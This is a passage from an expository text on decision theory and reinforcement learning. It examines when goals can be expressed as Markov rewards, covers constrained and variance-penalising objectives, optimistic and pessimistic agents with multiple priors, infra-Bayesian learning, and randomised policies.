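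To derive the reward formula, set the utility of the empty history to 0 and define the reward r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t. Let A be any history h and let B be the empty history. Since the two lotteries are equally good, their expected utilities are equal. Multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t followed by h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

and therefore

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

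Applying the formula repeatedly to a history t₁, t₂, t₃, … gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

The converse also holds. If a utility function has this form, putting t in front of A and B multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t), as the axiom requires, because the r(t) added to both cancels. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

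The result covers several kinds of goal. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent maximises its total reward. If it is always 0.9, the agent discounts in the usual way. If it is 0 for some step, nothing after that step matters, as when a game ends. The preferences determine γ(t), so the designer cannot choose the discount factor separately.

In fact, two utilities are enough to determine γ(t). The formula implies that u(t followed by t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so if r(t) is not zero,

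γ(t) = u(t followed by t)/u(t) − 1.

If doing something once is worth 1 and doing it twice is worth 1.9, its discount factor is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues use this relationship in an algorithm that constructs the rewards and discount factors from an agent's preferences. The algorithm assumes the preferences satisfy the axioms. If they don't, different comparisons can give different discount factors for the same step.

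### Coffee and tea

Suppose a first coffee is worth 1 and a second adds nothing, while tea is worth 1 whether or not the agent has had coffee. The utility of two coffees is then 1, and the formula says that

u(coffee, coffee) = 1 + γ(coffee) × 1,

so γ(coffee) must be 0. But coffee followed by tea has a utility of 2, and

u(coffee, tea) = 1 + γ(coffee) × 1,

so γ(coffee) must be 1. No Markov reward can represent these preferences, even with a different discount factor for every step.

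The preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms because they come from a utility function over histories. However, the agent is indifferent between coffee and tea at the start but prefers tea once it has had coffee, so its preferences aren't memoryless.

The repair is to record in the state whether the agent has already had coffee:

| Has had coffee? | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea |
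|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 0 | 1 |

The first and second coffees are now different kinds of step, so they can have different rewards, and the discount factor can be 1 at every step.

### Two tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study a designer, Alice, who wants to give an agent, Bob, a task by choosing his rewards. In the simplest version, Alice divides Bob's policies, which depend only on the current state, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The rewards express her task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all the others are worse. Abel and colleagues find two kinds of task that no Markov reward can express.

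One kind concerns a state that Bob never reaches. Suppose he starts in the left of two rooms and can stay or move to the right one. Alice accepts only the policy that stays in the left room and would take a particular action in the right room. A policy that differs only in what Bob would do in the right room produces the same history, so it gets the same rewards.

Bowling and colleagues think the fault in this case lies in the task. They assume that a preference between two policies must come from a preference between the histories those policies produce, and here the histories are identical. Alice could have a good reason to care about the room Bob never enters, since somebody might carry him there by mistake, but then the environment should include that possibility. The two policies would then produce different histories, and a reward could separate them.

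In the other kind of task, the right action in one place depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and can either mop or sweep in each. Alice wants one room mopped and the other swept, and doesn't mind which is which. Let x and y be the values of mopping and sweeping in the first room, and X and Y their values in the second, with any discounting included:

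| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mop the first room, sweep the second | yes | x + Y |
| Sweep the first room, mop the second | yes | y + X |
| Mop both | no | x + X |
| Sweep both | no | y + Y |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to x + y + X + Y, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. So if both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal too. Even if the acceptable policies have different values, they can't both be better than both of the others. The same problem arises when a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

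This task does violate the fifth axiom. Alice wants the second room swept if the first was mopped, and mopped if the first was swept. Under the axiom, what happens in the first room can only shrink or remove the difference between the two ways of treating the second, not reverse their order. As with the coffee, keeping a record of what happened in the first room solves the problem.

Such tasks seem to be common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of these sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. However, the designer must know the environment,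 because a task may be expressible in each of two environments but not by a single reward function for both.

### Goals with a constraint

Many practical goals combine something to maximise with a limit on something else. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises the expected sum of one reward while keeping the expected sum of another above a threshold. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, suspects that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives of this kind.

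Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can violate independence. In their example, an agent chooses left or right twice, so there are four possible histories. We can think of it as a delivery robot that must not, on average, use more than its allowance of energy. These payoffs produce the conflict:

| History | Parcels delivered | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 10 | −1 |
| Left, right | 4 | 0 |
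| Right, left | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even chance of "right, left" or "right, right", which delivers 1 parcel on average and saves 0.5 units of energy. Let B be "left, left". It delivers 10 parcels but exceeds the allowance, so the robot must prefer A. Now mix each of them equally with "right, right":

- Half A, half "right, right": 0.5 parcels, 0.75 units of energy saved.
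- Half B, half "right, right": 5 parcels, 0 units of energy saved.

Both mixtures are within the limit, so the robot prefers the one that contains B. Mixing in the same third option has reversed its preference, which violates independence.

This can also make the robot abandon a plan. Suppose a coin toss will either force it to go right twice or let it choose between A and B. Before the toss it plans to choose B, because the energy it might save by being forced right offsets the excess energy B uses. If it gets to choose and applies the limit afresh, B is no longer allowed, so it switches to A. Bowling and colleagues use such reversals to argue that a constrained objective is a questionable way to describe a goal. Some people may reject independence, but they find it much harder to accept that a goal should change when a possible history becomes certain.

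The limit makes more sense for a fleet of thousands of robots, because the energy that some robots save covers what others overspend. But then the outcome to evaluate is the fleet's total, and one robot's history is only a small part of it.

A strict limit can also violate continuity. The robot prefers "right, left" to "right, right", and it prefers both to "left, left". But any mixture of "right, left" and "left, left" that gives "left, left" a positive probability exceeds the allowance, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as "right, right". An agent with a lexicographic utility function also violates continuity.

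### Goals that penalise variance

A cautious designer may want returns to be predictable as well as high. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, and then chooses between an action that pays 0 and one that pays 1. The designer scores each policy by its average return minus three times the variance:

| Policy for the second step | Possible returns | Average | Variance | Score |
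|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Take the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy depends on the first reward, so the agent has to remember it. If the state doesn't record that reward, no Markov reward can make this policy the only optimal one, because with a Markov reward there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

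Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to their fifth axiom and recommend adding the missing information to the state. This makes the right policy optimal in this example, but it doesn't make the designer's preferences rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Under the same scoring rule, a certain return of 1 (score 1) is better than an even chance of 1 or 2 (score 0.75). Mixing each equally with a return of 3 changes the scores to −1 and about 0.19, which reverses the preference. The variance penalty therefore also violates independence, and adding memory to the state can't fix this.

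A designer who wants steady returns could instead penalise the squared distance between the total reward and a fixed target, such as 1. The score is then an ordinary expected utility, so independence holds. If the state includes the total reward so far, the change in the penalty at each step is a Markov reward. In this example, the agent would again choose the opposite of the first reward.

### Combining goals with different discount factors

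Even goals that each have a Markov reward may not have one in combination. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes a procrastinator who can either work or play each day. A day of play brings a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work brings 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives:

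| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the agent faces the same table every day, so it keeps putting off work and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

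Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that the preferences for each goal and the combined preferences all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good for every goal. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of the separate goals. Among options that are equally good for the first goal, the combined preferences depend only on the second goal, so they must use its discount factor. By the same argument, they must also use the discount factor of the first goal, which is possible only if the two discount factors are equal.

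The solution is for the agent to track elapsed time by storing a weight for each goal, which it multiplies by that goal's discount factor after every step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent works, as it planned. This adds only one number per goal to the agent's state.

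This restores consistency, but the weight of play keeps shrinking relative to work's, so the preferences of the first day govern the agent's whole life. If the agent is a household robot that serves a couple, or an institution that serves several generations, it isn't obvious why those who were there at the start should have so much control. Pitis therefore suggests letting the original weights fade gradually, which gives up a little dynamic consistency to be fairer to those who come later.

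### Does a richer state rescue the hypothesis or empty it?

Putting whatever matters about the past into the state solved the problem for the coffee drinker, the cleaning robot and the procrastinator. If the state contains the entire history, this works for every finite life, except when the goal violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because each reward can be the change in utility from the formula at the start. This supports the reward hypothesis, but it also suggests that the hypothesis has little content. It would be true of every consistent goal simply because we had let the rewards encode the whole utility function.

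The policies and rewards of Sunehag and Hutter's agents may already depend on the whole history, so an environment that depends on whether the agent has had coffee poses no special difficulty for AIXI. A practical agent, however, learns by treating some situations as alike. If every history is a new state, nothing the agent learns about one history necessarily applies to another.

How much of the past the state has to contain depends on the agent's preferences. For the coffee drinker, it must record the answer to one yes-or-no question. For an agent that values only the first taste of each of 20 drinks, it must record 20 answers, which gives 2²⁰ possible records, or about a million. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest sufficient record from the agent's preferences, for lives of fixed length. Two histories share a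 record if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whatever plan follows them, and remain equivalent after any further step. If the preferences satisfy some further conditions, the agent can plan backwards from the end of its life using these records instead of full histories.

Programmers often build the record by hand as a reward machine, a small program with a finite number of internal states. Certain events change the state, which determines the current rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must mine gold or platinum and then take it to a market. The agent earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so the machine's state has to record which metal it has collected. But finitely many states are not enough for tasks that require unlimited counting, such as returning exactly as many tools as one has borrowed.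 *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) proposes a more powerful kind of machine for such tasks.

More memory doesn't help with goals that violate the other axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) give the example of someone who considers happiness and justice incomparable. A single reward puts both on one scale, so it can't express that view, however detailed the state is. It also can't express Allais's choices if the outcomes are just sums of money. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that such goals aren't rational. But this makes the hypothesis a claim about which goals people ought to have, so the disputes over completeness and independence apply to it too.

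Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they stand for the same preferences. On this view, adding to the state enlarges the language. If we are allowed to enlarge it without limit, we can express any goal that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so the charge that the hypothesis is empty seems right. But if the state is fixed, the hypothesis can be false, as the coffee example shows.

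Designers can also specify goals in other ways. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms by the rankings of policies that each can express. Reward machines, long-run average rewards, formulas of temporal logic (which state what must happen always, eventually or next) and objectives that add a bonus for randomness can each express some task that the other three cannot. The most expressive formalisms can represent everything the rest can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no current method can optimise such expressive objectives in general.

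## What should an agent do if it cannot plan its whole life?

Strict rationality suits an agent that can work out the best policy for its whole life. Most agents can plan only a few steps or one game ahead. Like the agent that never gave up the option worth 0.9, they may never try anything unfamiliar.

Sunehag and Hutter propose looser axioms for agents that cannot plan their whole lives. They mainly change the symmetry axiom, as mentioned earlier, so that an agent may accept both sides of a bet. An agent may see the outcome of a bet only if it accepts, and what it learns early can raise its earnings later.

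### The axioms of weak rationality

As before, a bet x lists a reward for each of m outcomes, −x is its other side, and rejecting a bet pays 0. An agent is weakly rational if it satisfies four axioms:

- Disjoint completeness: the agent either accepts or rejects each bet, and never both.
- Optimism: if the agent rejects x, it does not reject −x.
- Convexity of rejecting: if the agent rejects x and y, it also rejects ax + by for all positive numbers a and b.
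- Sure losses: the agent rejects every bet that pays less than zero in every outcome.

An agent that rejects one side of a bet must accept the other, but it may also accept both. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent has a set of priors instead of a single one. It accepts every bet with a positive expected reward under at least one prior and rejects every bet with a negative expected reward under all of them.

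The proof resembles the one for strict rationality, but it uses one cone instead of two.

1. By convexity, the rejected bets form a convex cone. The cone can't fill the whole space, because the agent never rejects both x and −x.
2. A convex cone, together with its boundary, is the region shared by all the half-spaces that contain it and have the zero bet on their edge. Each of these half-spaces consists of the bets for which p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ ≤ 0, for some numbers p₁, …, pₘ that are not all zero.
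3. As in the earlier proof, none of these numbers can be negative, here because the cone contains every sure loss. Scaled to add up to 1, they form a prior, so each half-space corresponds to a prior.
4. A bet with a positive expected reward under one of these priors lies outside that prior's half-space, and so outside the cone. The agent doesn't reject it, so it must accept it. A bet with a negative expected reward under every prior lies inside all the half-spaces, and so inside the cone.

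Suppose there are two outcomes and the agent has the priors (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Each prior corresponds to a line through the origin, and the agent rejects only the bets below both lines. If the two priors were the same, the lines would coincide and the agent would be strictly rational, except perhaps about bets on the line.

For the agent, x is at least as good as y if it accepts x − y. This relation is transitive under the strict axioms but need not be under the weak ones. With the two priors above, (−0.5, −0.5) is at least as good as (1, −1.5), because the difference, (−1.5, 1), has an expected reward of 0.25 under the second prior. The bet (1, −1.5) is at least as good as no bet, because it has an expected reward of 0.25 under the first prior. But (−0.5, −0.5) is worse than no bet, because it is a sure loss. *Justifiable preferences* (Lehrer and Teper, 2011) studies a similar relation,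 in which one act is preferred to another if some prior gives it a higher expected utility.

Sunehag and Hutter's agent avoids going round in circles by giving each option a single score, its expected reward under the prior most favourable to it. It chooses the option with the highest score. That option is at least as good as every other, since the prior that gives it this score can't give any rival a higher one. Applied to policies, the rule is

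π° = arg max over π of [the highest V(π, ξ) for any ξ in Ξ],

where Ξ is the agent's set of priors over environments. The agent takes the first action of this policy, observes the result and calculates again.

### Two bets that lose together

The bets (1, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1) are each worth 0.25 under one of the two priors, so the optimist accepts either. Together they lose 0.5 whatever happens, which is why the strict axioms forbid accepting both. Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent making decisions in sequence does not accept several bets at a time, so it isn't necessarily vulnerable to such combinations.

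This reply is incomplete if both offers concern the same draw. An agent that judges the second bet by itself will accept it and lose. To avoid this, it has to remember the first bet and compare its total positions with and without the second. Keeping (1, −1.5) scores 0.25, and adding the second bet lowers the score to −0.5, so the agent refuses it.

The argument from learning is stronger. Suppose somebody tosses the same biased coin repeatedly and offers the two bets alternately, one per toss. The first outcome has a true probability of 0.7. While the agent accepts both bets, it loses 0.25 per toss on average, but it also sees every result. Suppose it drops a prior once that prior makes the results less than 1% as likely as the other prior does. This happens when one outcome has come up six more times than the other, since (7/3)⁶ is about 161, and it takes about 15 tosses on average.

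The agent will then almost certainly have kept the right prior. It accepts only (1, −1.5), which earns 0.25 on average each time. It lost about 3.7 while learning, which it recovers over roughly 30 further tosses. An agent with the single prior (0.5, 0.5) that looks only one toss ahead values both bets at −0.25 and rejects them. If it sees only the results of bets it accepts, it never finds out that one of them is profitable.

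But if each bet concerns a new and unrelated event, the agent can learn nothing useful from earlier results. A bookmaker can then pick at random which of the two bets to offer, and the optimist loses an average of 0.25 per bet for as long as it plays. The defence also fails if the coin is fair, because both bets then lose on average but neither prior would lead the agent to reject both. Accepting both sides is therefore reasonable only when early results help predict later ones and at least one of the agent's priors is right.

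### Choosing by the best case

Sunehag and Hutter also compare options whose returns are known only to lie within a range. The averages below assume that every value in a range is equally likely:

| Option | Range of returns | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 to 0.85 | 0.525 | 0.85 |

An agent that maximises the average chooses B, while the optimist chooses C. Neither chooses A, because its best case is worse than B's worst case.

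C is a poor choice for an agent that will choose only once. But suppose that one trial reveals C's exact return and that B always returns 0.75. Trying C lowers the agent's expected return on that choice by 0.225. The small chance that C turns out to be better raises the expected return on each later choice by about 0.0077, so the trial is worthwhile for an agent with at least 30 choices still to come. A strictly rational agent that planned that far ahead would try C. Optimism leads an agent with a short horizon to make the same choice without the calculation.

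But it is a crude substitute, because the optimist ignores how likely the best case is. If C's range were 0 to 0.81, the optimist would still try C first, but the trial would be worthwhile only for an agent with more than 150 choices left.

### A walk along a line

In another of Sunehag and Hutter's examples, an agent lives on a line of six places. It starts at the first and can move left or right at each step. The reward is 0 at the first place and −1 at each of the next four. At the sixth, the reward is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The agent can stay at the sixth place by continuing to move right.

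Suppose γ = 0.9. If the sixth place pays 1, walking there and staying is worth

−(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.6561/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.12.

If the sixth place gives a reward of −1, the agent should turn back at once, and the whole trip is worth about −6.13. The two environments are equally simple, so an agent that chooses its prior by Occam's razor has no reason to favour the good one. With equal weights, the trip is worth about −1.50, so the agent stays at the first place and never learns what reward the sixth gives.

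The optimist values the walk at 3.12 and goes. If the sixth place pays −1, it drops the favourable hypothesis and walks home.

A single prior can also be optimistic enough to make the agent take the walk. If we add a third environment in which the sixth place yields 10, and give all three the same weight, the walk is now worth about 19.7. The agent therefore goes, even if the third environment was never a real possibility.

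If the two original environments really are equally likely and γ = 0.9 is the true goal, staying at home is the right decision, so the example doesn't show that optimism has a higher expected return. Optimism protects the agent against receiving a reward of 0 for its whole life when something better was available.

### When do optimists converge on the best policy?

Sunehag and Hutter's theorem for a single prior has two conditions. First, the prior must dominate the true environment, meaning that it gives every history at least some fixed positive fraction of its true probability. A Bayesian agent meets this condition if it gives the true environment a positive weight. Second, from some time on, the highest value achievable under the prior must be at least as high as the highest value achievable in the true environment. If both hold, then with probability 1 the value of the agent's policy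 eventually comes within any given ε > 0 of the best available value and stays there.

The proof relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If a prior dominates the truth, its predictions about what will happen under the agent's own policy π become accurate. From then on,

true value of π ≥ value of π under the prior − ε ≥ best true value − ε.

The second step needs optimism. The agent's predictions become accurate only for the actions it takes, so without optimism it may keep underestimating the alternatives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI strongly believes that departing from a certain policy will bring zero reward forever. AIXI may then never test that belief, though extra exploration can ease the problem.

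With a finite set of priors, each must still dominate the true environment, but after each history only one has to be optimistic, and it can be a different one each time. This weaker condition holds automatically if the true environment is in the set. Using several priors also makes the choice of AIXI's prior less critical. The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, and nobody has found one language that is the natural choice for measuring it. An optimistic agent can use several languages and keep a prior for each.

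### Counting mistakes

Convergence may take arbitrarily long. Sunehag and Hutter bound the agent's mistakes when it considers finitely many deterministic environments, including the true one. The agent selects the environment with the highest achievable return among those that fit its history and follows the best policy for it. As soon as an observation or reward contradicts that environment, the agent drops it and selects another.

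A false environment does no harm if it is never contradicted, because the agent then receives exactly the return it expected, which is at least as much as any policy could earn in the true environment. Only finitely many environments can be contradicted, so the agent eventually behaves optimally.

Call a step poor if the value of the agent's policy is more than ε below the best value still available. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the number of poor steps is at most

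(N − 1) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ),

where N is the number of environments. With 11 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 10 × ln(100)/0.1, or about 460, however long the agent lives.

Rewards more than 44 steps away together add less than 0.1 to the return, because 0.9⁴⁴/(1 − 0.9) is about 0.097. If the selected environment predicts the next 44 steps correctly, the agent's policy is therefore within 0.1 of the best. This means poor steps can occur only during the 44 steps before a contradiction. With at most 10 contradictions, there are at most 440 poor steps. The formula gives a slightly higher number because it uses a simpler approximation.

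The bound compares the agent only with what is still possible after its past actions, so it doesn't count the harm from irreversible mistakes.

If the environments involve chance, the agent may never see anything that is impossible under a false one. As with the coin, it can instead drop any environment under which its history is less than z times as likely as under the best-fitting environment. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the agent's value then converges to the best available with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1). With two environments (N = 2) and z = 0.01, that probability is at least 99%.

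An agent with infinitely many hypotheses can start with a few and add more over time. In one version, it adds the next hypothesis when its current ones have seriously disagreed on fewer steps than a slowly growing budget allows. If the budget grows more slowly, the agent makes mistakes less often in the long run but takes longer to add the true environment to its list.

### Learning laws instead of whole environments

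The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments, and in general no agent can do better. This is a serious limitation because realistic classes of environments are enormous. If each observation consists of 20 yes-or-no features that never change, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible environments. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows about 48 million poor steps.

Sunehag and Hutter reduce it by building environments from laws. A law predicts only some features of the next observation, given the history and the action. A set of laws defines an environment if together they predict every feature and never contradict one another. In the example, 40 laws are enough, one for each possible value of each feature.

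When an environment makes a false prediction, at least one of its laws is false, and the agent can drop every environment that contains that law. The bound then uses the number of laws minus the smallest number of laws that can make up an environment, instead of the number of environments minus one. Here there are 40 laws and an environment needs at least 20, so the difference is 20 and the bound falls to about 920 poor steps.

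In this simple example, a single observation would reveal all 20 features anyway. The saving matters more when each mistake exposes only one false law, such as when an agent discovers that one door leads somewhere unexpected. The method depends on the designer finding laws that apply across many environments. If every environment needs its own law, the bound does not improve.

### Exploring for its own sake

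Other agents explore more directly. MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning) switches to exploration when its remaining hypotheses assign sufficiently different values to some policy, and then follows the policy whose values differ most. BayesExp has phases in which it pursues information instead of reward. Both have good theoretical guarantees, but Sunehag and Hutter consider them irrational even by the weak axioms.

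In the table, option A has a wider range than option B, so an agent that wants to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible tries A. Choosing A over B amounts to accepting the bet A − B, which yields between −0.8 and −0.4. That is a sure loss, so the fourth axiom requires the agent to reject it, and no set of priors can justify the choice. The optimist investigates whether an option is as good as it might be, but does not try a bad option just to learn how bad it is.

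This argument is convincing if the ranges include everything the agent could gain from the information, but an agent with a short horizon leaves some of it out. Reading the manual may earn nothing in the current game and still improve play in the next thousand, so an agent that plans one game at a time may see only a sure loss. A strictly rational agent with a full horizon would read it. For an agent with a short horizon, the axioms therefore rule out some exploration that seems wasteful only because the agent ignores later gains.

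Sunehag and Hutter suggest keeping MERL's method of dropping hypotheses but choosing actions optimistically. They show that this matches MERL's bound on mistakes, up to logarithmic factors, for an agent that cares only about its next reward. They conjecture the same result for agents that look further ahead.

### Pessimism and infra-Bayesianism

Economists more often pair sets of priors with a cautious decision rule. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised the rule that ranks each act by its expected utility under the prior in the set that is least favourable to it. They weaken independence, requiring only that mixing two acts with the same constant act leaves their ranking unchanged. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

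Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might want this. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A bet on black has a worst-case chance of 0, and so does a bet on yellow. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets gives a chance of exactly 1/3, whatever the mix. The pessimist therefore prefers the coin toss to either bet, whereas full independence would require indifference. The pessimist also prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most people do. The optimist reverses these last two preferences.

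In Sunehag and Hutter's framework, swapping the roles of accepting and rejecting turns optimism into pessimism. The agent then accepts a bet only if the bet is favourable under every prior. It rejects both (1, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1) and never walks along the line. Sunehag and Hutter consider caution suitable for passive prediction, where information arrives whatever the agent does, but an agent that learns by acting has to take some risks.

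Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, uses pessimism for another purpose, to give guarantees for learning agents when the true environment isn't among their hypotheses. Such guarantees usually assume that it is, but the real world is too complicated for an agent to model exactly, and an agent can't contain a complete model of a world that includes itself.

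An agent can fail badly when its true environment is not among its hypotheses. Suppose one action always gives a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0, and the agent believes that each observation is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Consider the policy "take the worse action while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, …, then switch permanently to the better one". The agent expects the pattern to break after two steps on average, so it judges the policy nearly perfect. But if the observations always alternate, an agent following this policy takes the worse action forever.

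An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments, so it can describe the world incompletely. For example, the set might contain every environment in which every second observation is 1, whatever the others are. The agent judges each policy by its result in the worst environment in the set. If the true environment belongs to the set, a policy that learns the hypothesis eventually does about as well as the best worst-case guarantee. In the example with the free and costly actions, the agent can include the hypothesis that any observations may occur. The free action is best in the worst case, so an agent that learns this hypothesis can't keep taking the costly one.

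The guarantee is weaker when the hypothesis is less informative. If a set includes an environment where every policy does badly, a guarantee of doing as well as the worst case means very little. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) concern how quickly agents can learn in such settings and how much computation they need. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with conventional ones.

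### Rectangular sets of priors

Both optimists and pessimists may abandon their plans. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, work through an example with an urn like Ellsberg's. It has 30 red balls among 90, and this time between 15 and 45 of the others are black and the rest are yellow. The agent will learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, can then choose between red and black. The table gives the lowest and highest chances of winning, before the report and after hearing "not yellow":

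| Bet | Before | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/2 to 5/6 | 2/5 to 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 to 3/5 |
| Red | 1/3 | 2/5 to 2/3 |
| Black | 1/6 to 1/2 | 1/3 to 3/5 |

Suppose yellow also wins. The pessimist plans to choose black, because 2/3 is higher than 1/2. After hearing "not yellow", it switches to red, because 2/5 is higher than 1/3. If yellow loses, the optimist plans to choose black, because 1/2 is higher than 1/3, but switches to red after hearing "not yellow", because 2/3 is higher than 3/5.

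A pessimist that foresees its own switch can still do badly. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) describes an agent in a similar tree that settles for a safe option with a worst-case value of 1/2. It could have had 2/3 if it could have trusted itself to carry out the better plan.

Epstein and Schneider (2002) prove in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that Gilboa and Schmeidler's pessimistic preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule and its set of priors is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining any of its probabilities for the next report with any of its conditional probabilities after each report always gives a prior in the set.

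The urn's set is not rectangular. The probability of yellow ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, and the probability of red given "not yellow" ranges from 2/5 to 2/3, but the two are linked. If few balls are yellow, many are black, so red is less likely among the rest. Making the set rectangular means allowing every combination. The worst case for "red or yellow" is still 1/2, but for "black or yellow" it falls to

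1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9.

The pessimist now plans to choose red from the start and keeps to its plan. The same enlargement also fixes the optimist's plan, because the best case for red rises to 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9 while the best case for black stays at 1/2.

But the enlarged set contains priors the agent knows to be false. One gives red a probability of 5/9, as if the urn held 50 red balls, although the agent knows it holds 30. The pessimist also loses its original preference for "black or yellow", the bet with the known chance. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such cases. They reply that the priors an agent uses to make decisions need not be the probabilities it considers possible, because those priors also reflect how the agent plans.

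Their approach works better when new uncertainty arises at each step. For example, an agent may believe that a price will rise or fall by 1 each day, and that the probability of a rise can change daily but stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Allowing every combination of daily probabilities then adds nothing the agent had ruled out. But if the probability is fixed and unknown, a rectangular set discards the fact that it is fixed, which the agent needs in order to learn from experience.

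Sunehag and Hutter's optimist doesn't need rectangular sets when its environments are deterministic. With geometric discounting, the most promising environment remains the most promising until an observation contradicts it, so the agent has no reason to change its plan before then. When the environments are stochastic, another one can become the most promising even if no observation has contradicted the first. The agent may then switch plans repeatedly, but the convergence theorem for several priors still applies.

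## Can a rational agent choose its actions at random?

Most of the policies discussed so far assign a single action to each history, but many learning programs give every action a probability and draw one. Suppose the can robot has one step left and values searching at 0.2 and waiting at 0.1. Tossing a fair coin between them is worth 0.15. Under the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a random choice is a lottery over the options, so its value is their weighted average, which never exceeds the value of the best one. The agent may toss a coin between equally good options, but it gains nothing from it.

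Randomness can still help an agent that has ordinary preferences but a poor memory. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) describes a driver who will pass 35 stop signs. Skipping one carries a 0.1 chance of a fine that costs 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three, at an average cost of 27.1, but a driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow it. For this driver, always stopping costs 28.1 and always skipping costs 71 on average, while skipping each sign with probability 0.1 costs only 27.4. A single coin toss at the start, between always stopping and always skipping, would not help. Randomizing separately at each sign helps because it produces a mixture of stops and skips, which no fixed rule without memory can do.

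An agent violates independence, however, if it prefers a coin toss between two options to either option alone. The pessimist at Ellsberg's urn had this preference about bets on black and yellow. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models such agents and reports an experiment in which people knew they were answering the same question three times in a row and still varied their answers.

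### The softmax rule and the entropy bonus

Let q₁, q₂, … be the values of the available actions. The softmax rule takes action a with probability

π(a) = exp(βqₐ) / (exp(βq₁) + exp(βq₂) + …),

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The positive number β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. Near 0, it chooses almost evenly, and as β grows, it takes the best action almost every time. Economists use the same formula under the name "multinomial logit", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

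Many programs that use this rule also add an entropy bonus to the value of each state. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices:

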